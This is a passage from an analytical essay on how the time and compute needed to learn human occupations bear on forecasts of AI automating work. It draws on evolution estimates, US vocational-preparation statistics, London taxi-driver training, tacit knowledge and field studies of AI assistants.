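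The neuroscientist Anthony Zador starts from the same mismatch in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), but he emphasises how much animals can do with almost no experience. A foal walks within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. The genome can't list every connection in the brain, but it can hold compact wiring rules that can produce capable circuits. Zador thinks most animal behaviour comes from such circuits rather than from clever learning algorithms. On his view, training an artificial network resembles evolution as well as individual learning, because the network starts with so little built in.

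A small genome limits how complex the brain's built-in structure can be, but it doesn't show how useful that structure is. Six billion bits are more than enough to encode good starting assumptions. But people are born far less capable than foals, so Zador's examples may apply less to us than to other animals.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to a different step, the inference from many abilities to a single power called intelligence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published Pinker's argument in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* Pinker accepts that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He compares a score that summarizes those results to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines may also have better sound systems, but the rating doesn't explain how an engine works. He expects AI to progress through particular mechanisms,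 and he cites self-driving cars, which took enormous engineering effort directed at driving.

In reply, Aaronson imagines a nineteenth-century sceptic hearing about a machine that plays music, writes documents, sends messages and does calculations. The sceptic could reasonably have asked why one device would do such different things. General-purpose computers do them all, because each task reduces to the same few operations. The analogy shows that one mechanism can support very different abilities, but not that the brain is such a mechanism. Pinker was also arguing about superintelligence, and he does not deny there that an ordinary person can learn many trades.

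Neither side's evidence undermines premise 1. Nobody evolved to be an electrician, so even a brain full of specialised modules must be able to combine and retrain them for new work. The dispute does affect premise 3, that developers could build an AI with the same ability. If Cannell is right, they need a good learning algorithm and a fairly simple starting point, whereas if Zador is right, the starting point contains much of what makes human learning fast.

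### General enough for which tasks?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that calling people general because they can specialise in anything, whether medicine, mathematics, plumbing or chess, defines generality by the things people happen to do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, yet he loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write. In their view, he seems good at chess only because other people are worse. They think people adapt extremely well within the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for and badly outside it, and don't notice because they can't see what they are missing.

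Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to this line of argument in 2025. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, they said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis seems to use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn any computable task, given enough time, memory and data. He and Musk compare the brain to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation.

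Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind. Even if the brain could in principle compute anything, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Hassabis and Musk's sense of "general" is too weak for the argument about jobs. An office computer from 1990 can also compute anything in principle, given enough time and memory, but it can't learn to be a nurse. Under Premise 2, each occupation takes few resources to learn, so an ability that might need a thousand years of practice doesn't help the argument. Goldfeder and colleagues' standard is too strong, because nearly all the tasks in their vast space of possible problems are ones that nobody would pay for.

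The argument depends on something in between: the ability to learn existing occupations to the standard employers accept, in a practical amount of time. Goldfeder and colleagues grant most of this when they say people can quickly learn a wide range of things. Individuals differ in which occupations they can learn, but the claim is about the brain design they share.

But existing occupations are an unusual sample of possible tasks. Employers can create only jobs that they can find people to do, so every occupation is one that some human brain has learned. Davidson's 2020 pay weights also leave out most of the work that machines had already taken over, such as long calculations, leaving the work at which human brains still compared well with machines.

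Human success across all these jobs is therefore less impressive than it looks, partly because people designed the jobs to suit human abilities. Premise 1 is still true, because it concerns only the jobs that exist. But an AI with a different design might learn many things that people can't and still struggle with a large share of paid work, because nobody designed that work around its strengths.

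### What evolution paid for

A child's brain is already the product of a very long evolutionary search, which the earlier estimate of 100,000 waking hours for shared learning leaves out. Cotra's Bio Anchors study estimates the computation in both a human lifetime and evolution. For a lifetime, she multiplies 1e15 FLOP per second by about 1e9 seconds (32 years) to get 1e24 FLOP. For evolution, she assumes that the nervous systems of all the animals alive at any one time together performed about 1e25 FLOP per second. Over roughly a billion years, that adds up to about 1e41 FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude more than a lifetime.

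Adding evolution to B would make conclusion A almost trivially true. In the worked example, learning all 1,000 occupations takes about 1.4e25 FLOP, which is negligible compared with the 1e41 FLOP for evolution, so the gap between the first job and the last would be practically zero. But the first job would require 100,000 times as much compute as Davidson's estimate for full automation, and nobody could afford that much.

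Developers probably don't need as much computation as evolution used. Evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, and most of the computation in Cotra's total took place in creatures about as simple as worms. Engineers can aim directly at learning ability and can study brains that already exist. In her forecast, Cotra gave the evolution estimate 10 percent of the weight and the lifetime estimate 5 percent, and put most of the rest on figures in between.

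The evolutionary total could also be too low, because it counts the animals' nervous systems but not the world they lived in, which a simulation would have to provide. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that intelligent observers will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if it fails to on nearly all others. Its success on Earth therefore doesn't show that the same amount of search would usually be enough.

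However much computation evolution used, everything it passes on through the genome fits into less than a gigabyte. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Sutskever describes this inheritance as "a small amount of the most useful information possible". His example is a patient whose brain damage removed his emotions. He could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that emotions help people judge how well they are doing before the final result is known, and that evolution built in some of this ability.

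He also thinks human emotions are relatively simple. If so, an AI might need only a short piece of code to do what they do, but someone would first have to discover that code. Extra compute might help with the search, although nobody can say how much.

### Mathematics and coding as a test

Sutskever argues that evolution's contribution is not the main reason people learn so well. He accepts that it could explain why teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, because they start with excellent vision. He thinks he could already recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five. But people also learn mathematics and coding well, without the head start that evolution gave them in vision and movement. He infers that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

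If he is right, most of the advantage lies in a general method that developers could find and use for every occupation. That would strongly support premises 3 and 4, but the inference has some weak points.

New skills can reuse old abilities. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has found evidence that infants already have basic systems for keeping track of objects, quantities and shapes, and school mathematics could build on all of these. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen found that readers of different languages use nearly the same small region of the visual cortex to recognise words. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so this region can't have evolved for reading, and people must be adapting one that was already good at something similar.

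People also invented mathematical notation and programming languages for other people to use. A notation that nobody could learn would not have survived, so the skills taught in classrooms had already been selected for whether human brains could learn them, just as occupations were.

Language is a weaker example than mathematics or coding. Sutskever first includes it with them, then emphasizes those two. People have been speaking for much longer than they have been writing, so evolution had more time to prepare them for speech. The matching language areas on both sides of the brain look like regions that evolution prepared for language.

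Still, reuse can't be the whole explanation. Infants have a sense of quantity, but something more must take people from there to calculus. A programmer can learn a language invented last year from a manual and a few days of practice. Even if people draw only on old abilities, they must have a very flexible way of combining them. Patel noted in the interview that models were already better than the average person at language, mathematics and coding, but Sutskever was sure that the average person was still better at learning. On balance, the evidence supports a powerful general method working on top of useful built-in structure, but it does not show how much of the speed of human learning comes from each.

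The division matters because some occupations depend on the built-in structure more than others. A programmer may need little of what evolution built in for movement, while a plumber or a nurse needs a lot of it. Sutskever and Goldfeder et al. both note that machines do not easily match the physical skills that people pick up with little effort. Every child acquires those skills, so for a person they are part of the shared learning. For an AI, they could be a separate expense that can be put off until the AI starts physical work.

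Suppose an AI needs the equivalent of 100,000 hours to learn what office jobs require, and another 100 million hours to make up for evolution's head start in perception and movement. If office jobs are enough for partial automation, then partial automation takes about 100,000 hours and full automation takes about 100 million. Full automation therefore takes about 1,000 times as many hours, even though no single occupation takes more than 20,000 hours to learn once the AI has both the office skills and the perception and movement.

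## How long people take to learn an occupation

The worked example assumed that the easiest fifth of occupations take 40 hours each to learn, the average one takes 4,000 and the longest takes 20,000. Premise 2, that learning one occupation takes little time compared with shared learning, depends on real training times being near these figures. The long training for some occupations seems to contradict this premise. An electrician usually spends four or five years as an apprentice, and an American surgeon trains for at least nine years after a first degree.

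But the premise is about the ratio of occupational training to shared learning. Five years of full-time work, at 2,000 hours a year, is 10,000 hours, a tenth of the 100,000 waking hours of shared learning in the worked example. Even training that takes up a large part of a career can therefore be short compared with childhood.

### What American employers require

The US Department of Labor uses a nine-level scale, called specific vocational preparation, to measure the time a worker needs to learn the techniques, information and skills for a particular job. Level 1 is a short demonstration, and levels 2 to 5 end at one month, three months, six months and one year. Levels 6 to 8 end at two, four and ten years, and level 9 is anything longer.

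The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers about what their jobs require, regardless of their current workers' qualifications. Its *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2024) reports that 1.7 percent of workers were in jobs that required no more than a four-hour demonstration, and another 34.2 percent were in jobs that required up to a month of preparation. Its *Half of civilian workers required over 1 year of preparation time* (2023) reports that in 2022, 53.7 percent of workers were in jobs that required more than a year.

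| Level | Preparation time | Share of US workers | Occupations in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 4 hours | 1.7% (2024) | None |
| 2 | Over 4 hours, up to 1 month | 34.2% (2024) | The easiest fifth, at 40 hours |
| 3 to 5 | Over 1 month, up to 1 year | About 10% (the remainder) | Not specified |
| 6 to 9 | Over 1 year | 53.7% (2022) | The average, at 4,000 hours, and the longest, at 20,000 |

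The bureau advises against comparing different years of the survey, so the remainder in the third row is only a rough guide. Still, few jobs seem to fall between the large share that people learn in weeks and the even larger share that they learn in years. About 96 percent of cashiers needed between four hours and a month, while 93 percent of workers in business and financial operations needed more than a year.

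Degree requirements give a rough idea of how far preparation extends beyond one year. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey*, 17.7 percent of workers in 2025 had jobs that required a bachelor's degree, and another 4.3 percent had jobs that required a master's or professional degree. A bachelor's degree counts as two to three years of preparation, so at least 22 percent of workers had jobs that took two years or more to prepare for.

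The worked example's average of 4,000 hours is two years of full-time work, the top of level 6. That is plausible, because the mean for all workers is just under two years if the jobs above the one-year mark take three and a half years on average. The longest occupation, at 20,000 hours, is ten years of full-time work, the top of level 8. Some jobs take longer. Surgical residents in the United States may work up to 80 hours a week, so five years of residency can come to nearly 20,000 hours, on top of four years of medical school. A figure of 30,000 hours would fit surgeons better. With separate copies, that figure raises the gap from 0.08 to 0.11 orders of magnitude.

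The 40 hours for the easiest fifth may be too low, because Davidson weights tasks by pay and quickly learned jobs tend to pay badly. Suppose jobs in levels 1 and 2 pay half the average wage. The 36 percent of workers who do them then earn 18 percent of all pay, so the easiest fifth of paid work includes every job that people learn within a month and a few that take longer. Raising the 40 hours to 160, a full working month, reduces the gap for a single system from 1.6 orders of magnitude to 1.5 and hardly affects the gap for separate copies.

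### How much of the time is learning?

The scale leaves out general schooling. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Minimum formal education*, high school counts as no preparation because it isn't relevant to any specific occupation, while a doctorate counts as six years. The scale therefore roughly separates occupation-specific learning from shared learning.

The preparation time that the scale counts is often spent doing ordinary work. Time in a less responsible job counts if that job leads to the one in question. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that employers required earlier work experience for 42.9 percent of workers in 2024. A restaurant manager who first waits tables for two years learns something about restaurants, but spends most of that time serving food. On-the-job training is usually far shorter. The Bureau's *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2019)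 put its average length at 34 days in 2018, or about 270 hours if these were eight-hour days.

Employers may also ask for more education than the work needs. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a degree could raise a person's pay even if it taught nothing useful, as long as able people found it easier to get. Employers would then require degrees to sort applicants. To the extent that they do this, the survey overstates how long the work takes to learn.

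Adam Smith made a similar complaint about apprenticeships. English law had required seven years for many trades since 1563, and in *The Wealth of Nations* he called such long terms "altogether unnecessary". He granted that inventing the first watches must have taken long, deep thought, but he believed that once people understood how to make them, a master could explain the whole process to a young man in a few weeks, perhaps a few days. He thought the real purpose of long apprenticeships was to limit the number of competitors.

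Smith made a large exception for dexterity, which he said takes a lot of practice even in common trades. He thought young workers would get this practice faster if they were paid as workmen and charged for any materials they spoiled. So he was claiming that a trade can be explained quickly, not that a beginner could match a master after a few weeks. He also had no measurements of how quickly apprentices learned.

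Later evidence gives him some support. The economic historian Patrick Wallis found in *Apprenticeship and Training in Premodern England* (2008) that a large share of apprentices in seventeenth-century London left before their term ended. A master spends time training an apprentice at first and gets cheap labour in return later. A seven-year term is how long the two agreed to work together, so we can't infer from it when the apprentice stopped learning much.

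In 1940, American arms factories needed lenses for bombsights and periscopes, but there were not enough people who could grind them. The government had just set up Training Within Industry, a programme to help factories train workers quickly, and lens grinding was one of its first problems. By the usual account, a skilled lens grinder took about five years to train, and the programme cut this to months. Retellings differ on how many months, and nobody compared the new recruits with a matched group trained the old way.

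Part of the improvement came from better teaching. In the programme's method, Job Instruction, supervisors divided a job into steps and picked out the few points in each that determined success or failure. They then demonstrated the job, watched the learner do it and explain it, and came back later to check.

But the programme also divided up the job. A fully trained lens grinder did about twenty kinds of work. Most were simple enough for newcomers, which left the hardest for the experienced grinders. A newcomer who learned one kind of work in three months had not learned the old occupation, and learning all twenty at that rate would still take five years. Splitting the job could explain most or even all of the reduction.

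In the programme's final survey, all of the roughly 600 plants reported cutting training time by at least a quarter. The plants were reporting to the organisation that had trained them, but such a reduction seems believable for ordinary factory work. It is also much smaller than the 90 percent reduction for lens grinders, from five years to six months.

Splitting a job is legitimate in the compute argument because Davidson's milestones are about tasks, and a developer could train one copy of an AI for each of the twenty kinds of lens work. But if the work needs someone who understands all twenty together, such as a person who can tell from a flaw in the finished lens which stage went wrong, at least one worker or copy has to do the longer training.

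### Four years of learning London's streets

London taxi drivers are better evidence that some long training is spent learning. To get a licence for the whole city, trainees memorise about 25,000 streets and thousands of landmarks, and answer examiners' questions about routes from memory. Most of those who qualify take three or four years.

Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire of University College London studied trainee London taxi drivers in *Acquiring "the Knowledge" of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes* (2011). They scanned the brains of 79 trainees and 31 similar people who were not training, tested their memory, and repeated both three to four years later. By then 39 trainees had qualified. Another 20, who had failed or given up, came back for the second scan.

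At the start, the groups did not differ in their brain scans or memory scores. At the end, the drivers who had qualified had more grey matter (the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies) than at the start in the rear part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation. The trainees who had failed and the people who had never trained showed no such change.

Woollett and Maguire scanned the same people before and after training, so their result is much stronger than a comparison between taxi drivers and everyone else. A difference between those groups could mean that people with a large hippocampus become taxi drivers. But the study was not randomised, and the trainees who qualified may have differed from the rest in ways that the first tests missed.

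Both groups of trainees became better at judging distances between London landmarks than the people who had never trained. But the qualified drivers did worse than the untrained people on some other tasks, such as redrawing a complicated figure from memory after a delay. The disadvantage was limited, but learning a new skill can apparently weaken some of a person's other abilities.

Those who qualified reported studying about 34 hours a week, compared with about 17 for those who failed. At 34 hours a week, three to four years of study is roughly 5,000 to 7,000 hours, or 5 to 7 percent of the shared learning in the worked example. So even one of the best-documented cases of slow, difficult learning that visibly changes the brain is consistent with premise 2.

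The London drivers' training also shows that the time people take to learn a job can be a poor predictor of a machine's costs. A computer can store a map of London in seconds and find a route with very little calculation. Most of what the trainees spent four years learning is hard only for a brain, although a driver still has to know what to do when a road is closed.

### Learning after the training ends

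The survey measures what a worker needs for basic performance. Workers keep improving after that, so an AI that replaced an average worker would have to match someone with years of experience.

Economists estimate the value of that experience from wages. In *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital* (2009), Gueorgui Kambourov and Iourii Manovskii used a survey that has followed American households since 1968 and found that five years in an occupation raises a worker's wages by 12 to 20 percent, other things being equal. After they accounted for this, extra years with the same employer or in the same industry added relatively little. Workers who switch occupations therefore seem to lose mainly skill at the occupation they leave.

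Wages are an imperfect measure of skill because they can rise with seniority and because people who suit an occupation are more likely to stay in it. Kambourov and Manovskii tried to correct for the second problem statistically, which is hard to do completely. Still, their estimate suggests that a worker who can do the job to a basic standard has most of the value of an experienced one.

Counting all five years as learning would add 10,000 hours, raising the average occupation from 4,000 hours to 14,000, or 14 percent of shared learning. This is surely too much, because accountants spend most of their fifth year doing things they already know how to do.

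### People who never qualify

All these times come from people who finished. Half of Woollett and Maguire's trainees did not, and many people fail other demanding courses too. Jens Bennedsen and Michael Caspersen surveyed university teachers around the world and estimated that the average failure rate in introductory programming was 33 percent in 2007 and 28 percent in 2019. Roughly a third of trainees at the American academy for air traffic controllers have failed in recent years.

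Low failure rates can also be misleading. About 96 percent of American medical students graduate within six years, but medical schools turn away more than half their applicants. We don't know how many of the rejected applicants would have made competent doctors, or how long they would have taken.

Some people fail because they run out of money or lose interest. The London trainees who failed had studied half as many hours a week as those who passed, and we can't tell whether they would have passed if they had studied as much. Others put in the hours and still fail, perhaps because people differ in general intelligence or in something narrower, such as eyesight or steadiness of hand. So "any brain can learn any job" is false if it means every individual person, but premise 1 is only about the design that people share.

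The difference matters less for software than for people. An employer who needs a hundred air traffic controllers has to find a hundred people who can pass, but a developer needs only one copy of an AI to pass and can then duplicate it. If half of all training attempts failed at random, the developer would need two attempts on average, which would double the total spent on the occupation without making the largest single run any bigger.

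The failures would be more serious if they were not random. Different people have learned surgery, air traffic control and advanced mathematics, but perhaps no single person could have learned all three. An AI that learned only as well as an average person might then fail at some occupations no matter how many copies tried. The developer would need either a learner with the strengths of several unusual people or several different learners, and either could add to the cost of shared learning.

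### Waiting takes years but little computation

Much of the time in a long training is spent waiting for something to happen. A farmer sees one harvest a year, so ten harvests take ten years however fast the farmer thinks. A trainee doctor may wait months for a patient with an uncommon disease. An airline pilot can go through a whole career without an engine failure, so airlines use simulators to teach pilots how to handle one.

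The years a person takes to learn farming include time spent waiting for crops to grow, when a computer could stop running. If each season contains 200 hours of observations and decisions that a farmer can learn from, ten seasons provide 2,000 hours. At Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's speed, processing those hours takes 7.2e21 FLOP, or 2 percent of shared learning. Counting ten years of full-time work instead would give a figure ten times as large.

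Davidson's long-horizon evidence suggests a compute gap of over 5 orders of magnitude if training examples need compute in proportion to their length. That assumption is reasonable when the system has to think and act throughout, as it might when running a month-long project. But if the system mostly waits for a result, a month-long example may need little more compute than a short one.

Copies of an AI could also gain experience in parallel. A hundred copies on a hundred farms would see a hundred harvests in one year, and if they pooled what they learned, each would have more experience of harvests than any farmer gets in a lifetime. But they couldn't find out within a year how a new way of pruning affects an orchard after ten years. More chips wouldn't help unless someone could build a simulation good enough to replace the orchard, and running that simulation would also take compute.

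Slow feedback can therefore delay full automation without greatly increasing the compute it requires. Davidson allows firms only a year to put an AI to work, so an occupation that depends on ten-year results might fail his test for a long time, even if automating it took almost no extra FLOP. Dividing the compute gap by the growth rate of effective compute doesn't account for this delay.

### How long would training have to be?

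Long training makes c, the amount of learning one occupation takes, larger than the phrase "modest training" suggests. Two years is a reasonable average for the preparation that employers require, and the hardest occupations take ten years or more. The time people spend actually learning is probably shorter, since training also includes routine work, such as carrying plates, and waiting, such as for a harvest.

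People can't spend more than a working lifetime learning an occupation, which limits c. Someone who worked full-time for 45 years and kept learning until the last day would learn for 90,000 hours, slightly less than the 100,000 hours of shared learning. If separate copies of an AI start with the same shared learning, a copy that trains for these 90,000 hours needs 1.9 times as much total compute as a copy that learns an easy job, a difference of 0.28 orders of magnitude.

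Learning time alone could produce a compute gap of even 1 order of magnitude only if an occupation took 900,000 hours to learn, or 450 years of full-time work. A gap of 4 orders of magnitude, Davidson's best guess, would require about half a million years. So if the gap is wide, long apprenticeships can't be the only reason.

They matter more for a single system that has to learn every occupation itself, because its training has to include all of them. If the average rose from 4,000 to 8,000 hours and the easiest fifth stayed at 40 hours, that system's gap would grow from 1.6 to 1.9 orders of magnitude.

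The limit set by human careers applies to an AI only if the AI needs shared learning and occupation-specific learning in the same proportions as a person. Suppose an AI did the shared learning as efficiently as a child but needed a thousand times as much experience as an adult to learn each occupation. It would then need 40,000 hours to learn an easy job and 20 million hours to learn the one that takes longest, and the gap between separate copies would be about 2.2 orders of magnitude instead of 0.08.

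## Knowledge that cannot be written down

An experienced nurse can often tell that a patient is about to get worse, but may be unable to explain how. A mechanic may recognise a fault by its sound but be unable to describe the sound. If much of every occupation depends on knowledge like this, which never gets into books or manuals, a system that learns only from text will not acquire it, however large the system is.

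People pick up such knowledge during their training and first years at work, so training times already include much of it. The objection is that a developer may be unable to reproduce that learning with compute. A human-like learner could presumably learn what a nurse knows if it had a nurse's experience, but text doesn't provide that experience. Premise 4, that an AI's training costs would have the same shape as a person's, could therefore be false for any system that learns from text alone.

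### What people know but cannot tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called this tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a friend's face among thousands but usually can't say how. In an earlier book, he worked out the rule that keeps a cyclist upright. When the bicycle starts to tip, the rider steers in the direction of the fall, and for a given tilt the curve must be four times as tight at half the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without having heard of it, and memorising it would not be enough to teach a beginner to ride.

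In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe with some effort, but they may be keeping it secret or may not realise that a learner needs to hear it. Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do but we cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it by living there. Examples include the rules of a language and the unwritten conventions a cyclist uses to judge which drivers will give way.

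Most skills combine all three. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins uses the example of a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but he thinks they cannot judge how far a loaf may differ from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that standard belongs to the society that eats the bread. He thinks people could in principle put relational and somatic knowledge into words, but not collective knowledge, at least "as far as we can foresee".

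### Copying a laser

Collins became interested in the subject through physicists who were trying to copy one another's equipment. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) describes how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at much higher pressure than earlier designs. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970, after two years of secrecy. The laser was not expensive or enormous, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

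In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building TEA lasers. He interviewed members of all seven, and later of the five North American laboratories that had passed on the technique. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories with working lasers had all learned from another laboratory that had one, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. Even then, many attempts failed after the first visit, and the builders had to go back or call again. Scientists twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser himself, and failed both times.

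Some of the missing knowledge was simple. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that a scientist working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor, which stores electric charge, on the bench. The wire from it to the top electrode was then too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

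Visits could also pass on mistakes. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. But a British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Collins studied only a few laboratories, and he chose a new experimental device partly because tacit knowledge is easier to see there than in an established or theoretical field. He also didn't claim that building the laser from published sources was impossible. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) reports a similar delay. Western scientists needed about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of how well sapphire vibrates, and he attributes at least part of that delay to missing tacit knowledge.

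Collins later concluded that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational, which makes the case less discouraging for AI than it first appears. "Keep the wire short" and "banister rail will do" are easy to write down once someone knows they matter. They were missing from the journals in 1971, partly because competing laboratories withheld information and partly because the builders didn't know which details were important. One builder told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how the laser worked.

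A language model trained on every TEA laser paper available in 1971 would have lacked the same details, and ten thousand times more compute would not have added them to its training data. A very capable model might have worked out from general physics that a long wire would cause trouble, so better reasoning can sometimes make up for missing data. But the people who built the first lasers also knew a lot of physics, and they still had to learn much of this by trial and error.

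### Rules and examples

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used Polanyi's idea to explain which work computers had taken over. He pointed out that a programmer can automate a task only by writing down the steps. This is possible for much of bookkeeping, filing and repetitive factory work, but much harder for cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl, recognising a bird from a glimpse or writing a persuasive paragraph, because people do these things without knowing exactly how. Autor argued that this helped explain why computers displaced many clerks and production workers in the middle of the pay scale, while better-paid managers and lower-paid cleaners kept their jobs.

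AI researchers ran into the same problem in the 1980s, when they built "expert systems" out of hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. They got the rules by interviewing experts, who could report only what they could put into words. Brynjolfsson and Li note in *The Economics of Generative AI* (2024) that these systems helped diagnose diseases and recommend loans but had limited commercial success. Researchers later turned to systems that learn from examples.

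Learning from examples doesn't require anyone to state the rules. Children speak grammatically long before they hear of grammar, and a neural network can learn to recognise a person from photographs without a list of that person's features. Language models now write persuasive paragraphs, one of the tasks on Autor's list. Their training data includes books, which contain millions of such paragraphs but rarely explain how to write one.

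Algebra is a good test because Collins argued in a 1974 article that even algebra depends on tacit rules that may be impossible to formulate. A student must know that *x* means the same in chalk as in print, that it may mean something else in the next problem, and that a capital *X* is sometimes a different symbol. Collins thought a list of such rules would never be complete enough to guide anyone. Language models now do algebra well without having been given such a list.

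People who can't state the rules of a skill will struggle to program it, but they may still be able to train a system to do it if the examples show the skill. A persuasive letter contains nearly everything that makes it persuasive, but a nurse's note that a patient looked unwell leaves out what the nurse saw.

### Support agents who learned from a chat assistant

Customer support by text chat is close to the ideal case for learning from examples, since the conversation is most of the work and the company can save all of it. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied 5,172 support agents at a large company that sells business software. The company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3 that followed each chat and suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. Because agents got access at different times, the economists could compare those who had the assistant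 with those still waiting for it.

Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The gain was 30 percent for less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

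Some evidence suggests that the assistant spread the habits of the best agents. After it arrived, low-skilled agents began to write more like high-skilled ones. Agents also kept some of their gains during software outages, especially if they had followed the assistant's suggestions closely. If they had only been copying and pasting, the improvement should have disappeared when the suggestions did.

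Some of what the agents learned may have been facts about the product that a better manual could have taught them, but learning such facts seems less likely to explain why their style changed. A machine could apparently extract at least part of a good agent's skill from examples and pass it on, whether or not the agent could have explained it.

The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, which agents seldom saw but which appeared often enough in the data to learn from. When a topic had too few examples, the assistant might offer no suggestion. The limit was the number of recorded conversations, which a larger training run would not have increased.

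That result comes from one company, which did not assign the assistant at random. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, found that generative AI could improve agents' interactions with customers without improving how problems were resolved. It also disrupted the work of the best agents. A system can therefore learn a good agent's manner without learning everything needed to solve the customer's problem.

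### Laboratory novices with language models

Laboratory work is much less text-based. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone on a series of biology tasks over eight weeks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025.

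Only four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent), so the difference means very little. When the researchers later pooled the results for all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have been slightly harmful or very helpful.

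These results fit the view that hands-on skill is hard to learn from text, but there are other possible explanations. The models may have given poor advice, or the novices may not have known what to ask. Neither group had a human teacher, so the trial can't show whether an expert giving advice by text would have done any better. The trial also tested whether AI could help people acquire a skill, not whether an AI with cameras and robotic hands could acquire it through practice. The models are also more than a year old.

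### Young workers and textbook knowledge

If AI learns mostly what people have written down, it should compete first with workers who know the textbook but have little experience. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) offers this as one possible explanation for a fall in young people's employment. The paper uses payroll records covering millions of American workers and ranks occupations by how much of the work language models could affect.

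Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. It grew by about 10 percent in the other three-fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), compared with a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025. The shortfall comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young workers. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the economists find no sign of widespread job losses.

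To test the explanation, they scored each occupation on two kinds of knowledge. The score for codified knowledge, the kind that schools and manuals teach, mainly reflects how much formal education the job requires. The score for tacit knowledge mainly reflects how much work experience and on-the-job training the job requires. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations with more codified knowledge, and employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations with more tacit knowledge.

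The result for codified knowledge is no longer statistically significant once the economists account for the share of college graduates in each occupation, although the result for tacit knowledge remains significant. The same adjustment reduces the difference in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths from about 18 percentage points to 9. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates' job prospects. But if AI competes with what colleges teach, accounting for college also removes part of AI's effect, so the true figure could be anywhere between 9 and 18 points.

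Higher interest rates explain almost none of the difference in this data. Lambert and Schindler, economists who used online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI and hiring, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this with payroll records. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and then lost ground before ChatGPT was released. By November 2022 they were back at about their earlier relative position, so a return to normal can't easily explain the three years of decline that followed. The first version of the paper, from August 2025, described its evidence as consistent with AI having begun to affect entry-level workers. The 2026 version puts more emphasis on these rival explanations and explicitly states that it does not estimate AI's causal effect.

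Even if AI caused the whole decline, the scores would be a poor guide to what AI can learn. Required experience includes a lot of routine work. An experienced support agent would also score well on tacit knowledge, even though the chat assistant partly copied that knowledge. The pattern may only mean that companies have recorded less of what senior workers do.

### Which obstacles more compute can remove

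The obstacle to learning relational knowledge is missing data. A firm can film its best workers, ask them to explain their decisions or let an AI follow their correspondence. At the brain speed used earlier, processing 1,000 hours of this material would take only 1 percent of the compute needed for the 100,000 hours of shared learning. It would be harder to find out what to record and persuade people to share it. Workers who expect the AI to replace them may be no more open than the rival laser builders were. Firms could do much of this collecting within the year that Davidson allows them.

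Learning somatic knowledge requires a body, or a simulation good enough to practise in. Davidson counts deciding how to move a robotic hand as a cognitive task, but not the movement itself. Learning to make that decision probably takes experience with a hand.

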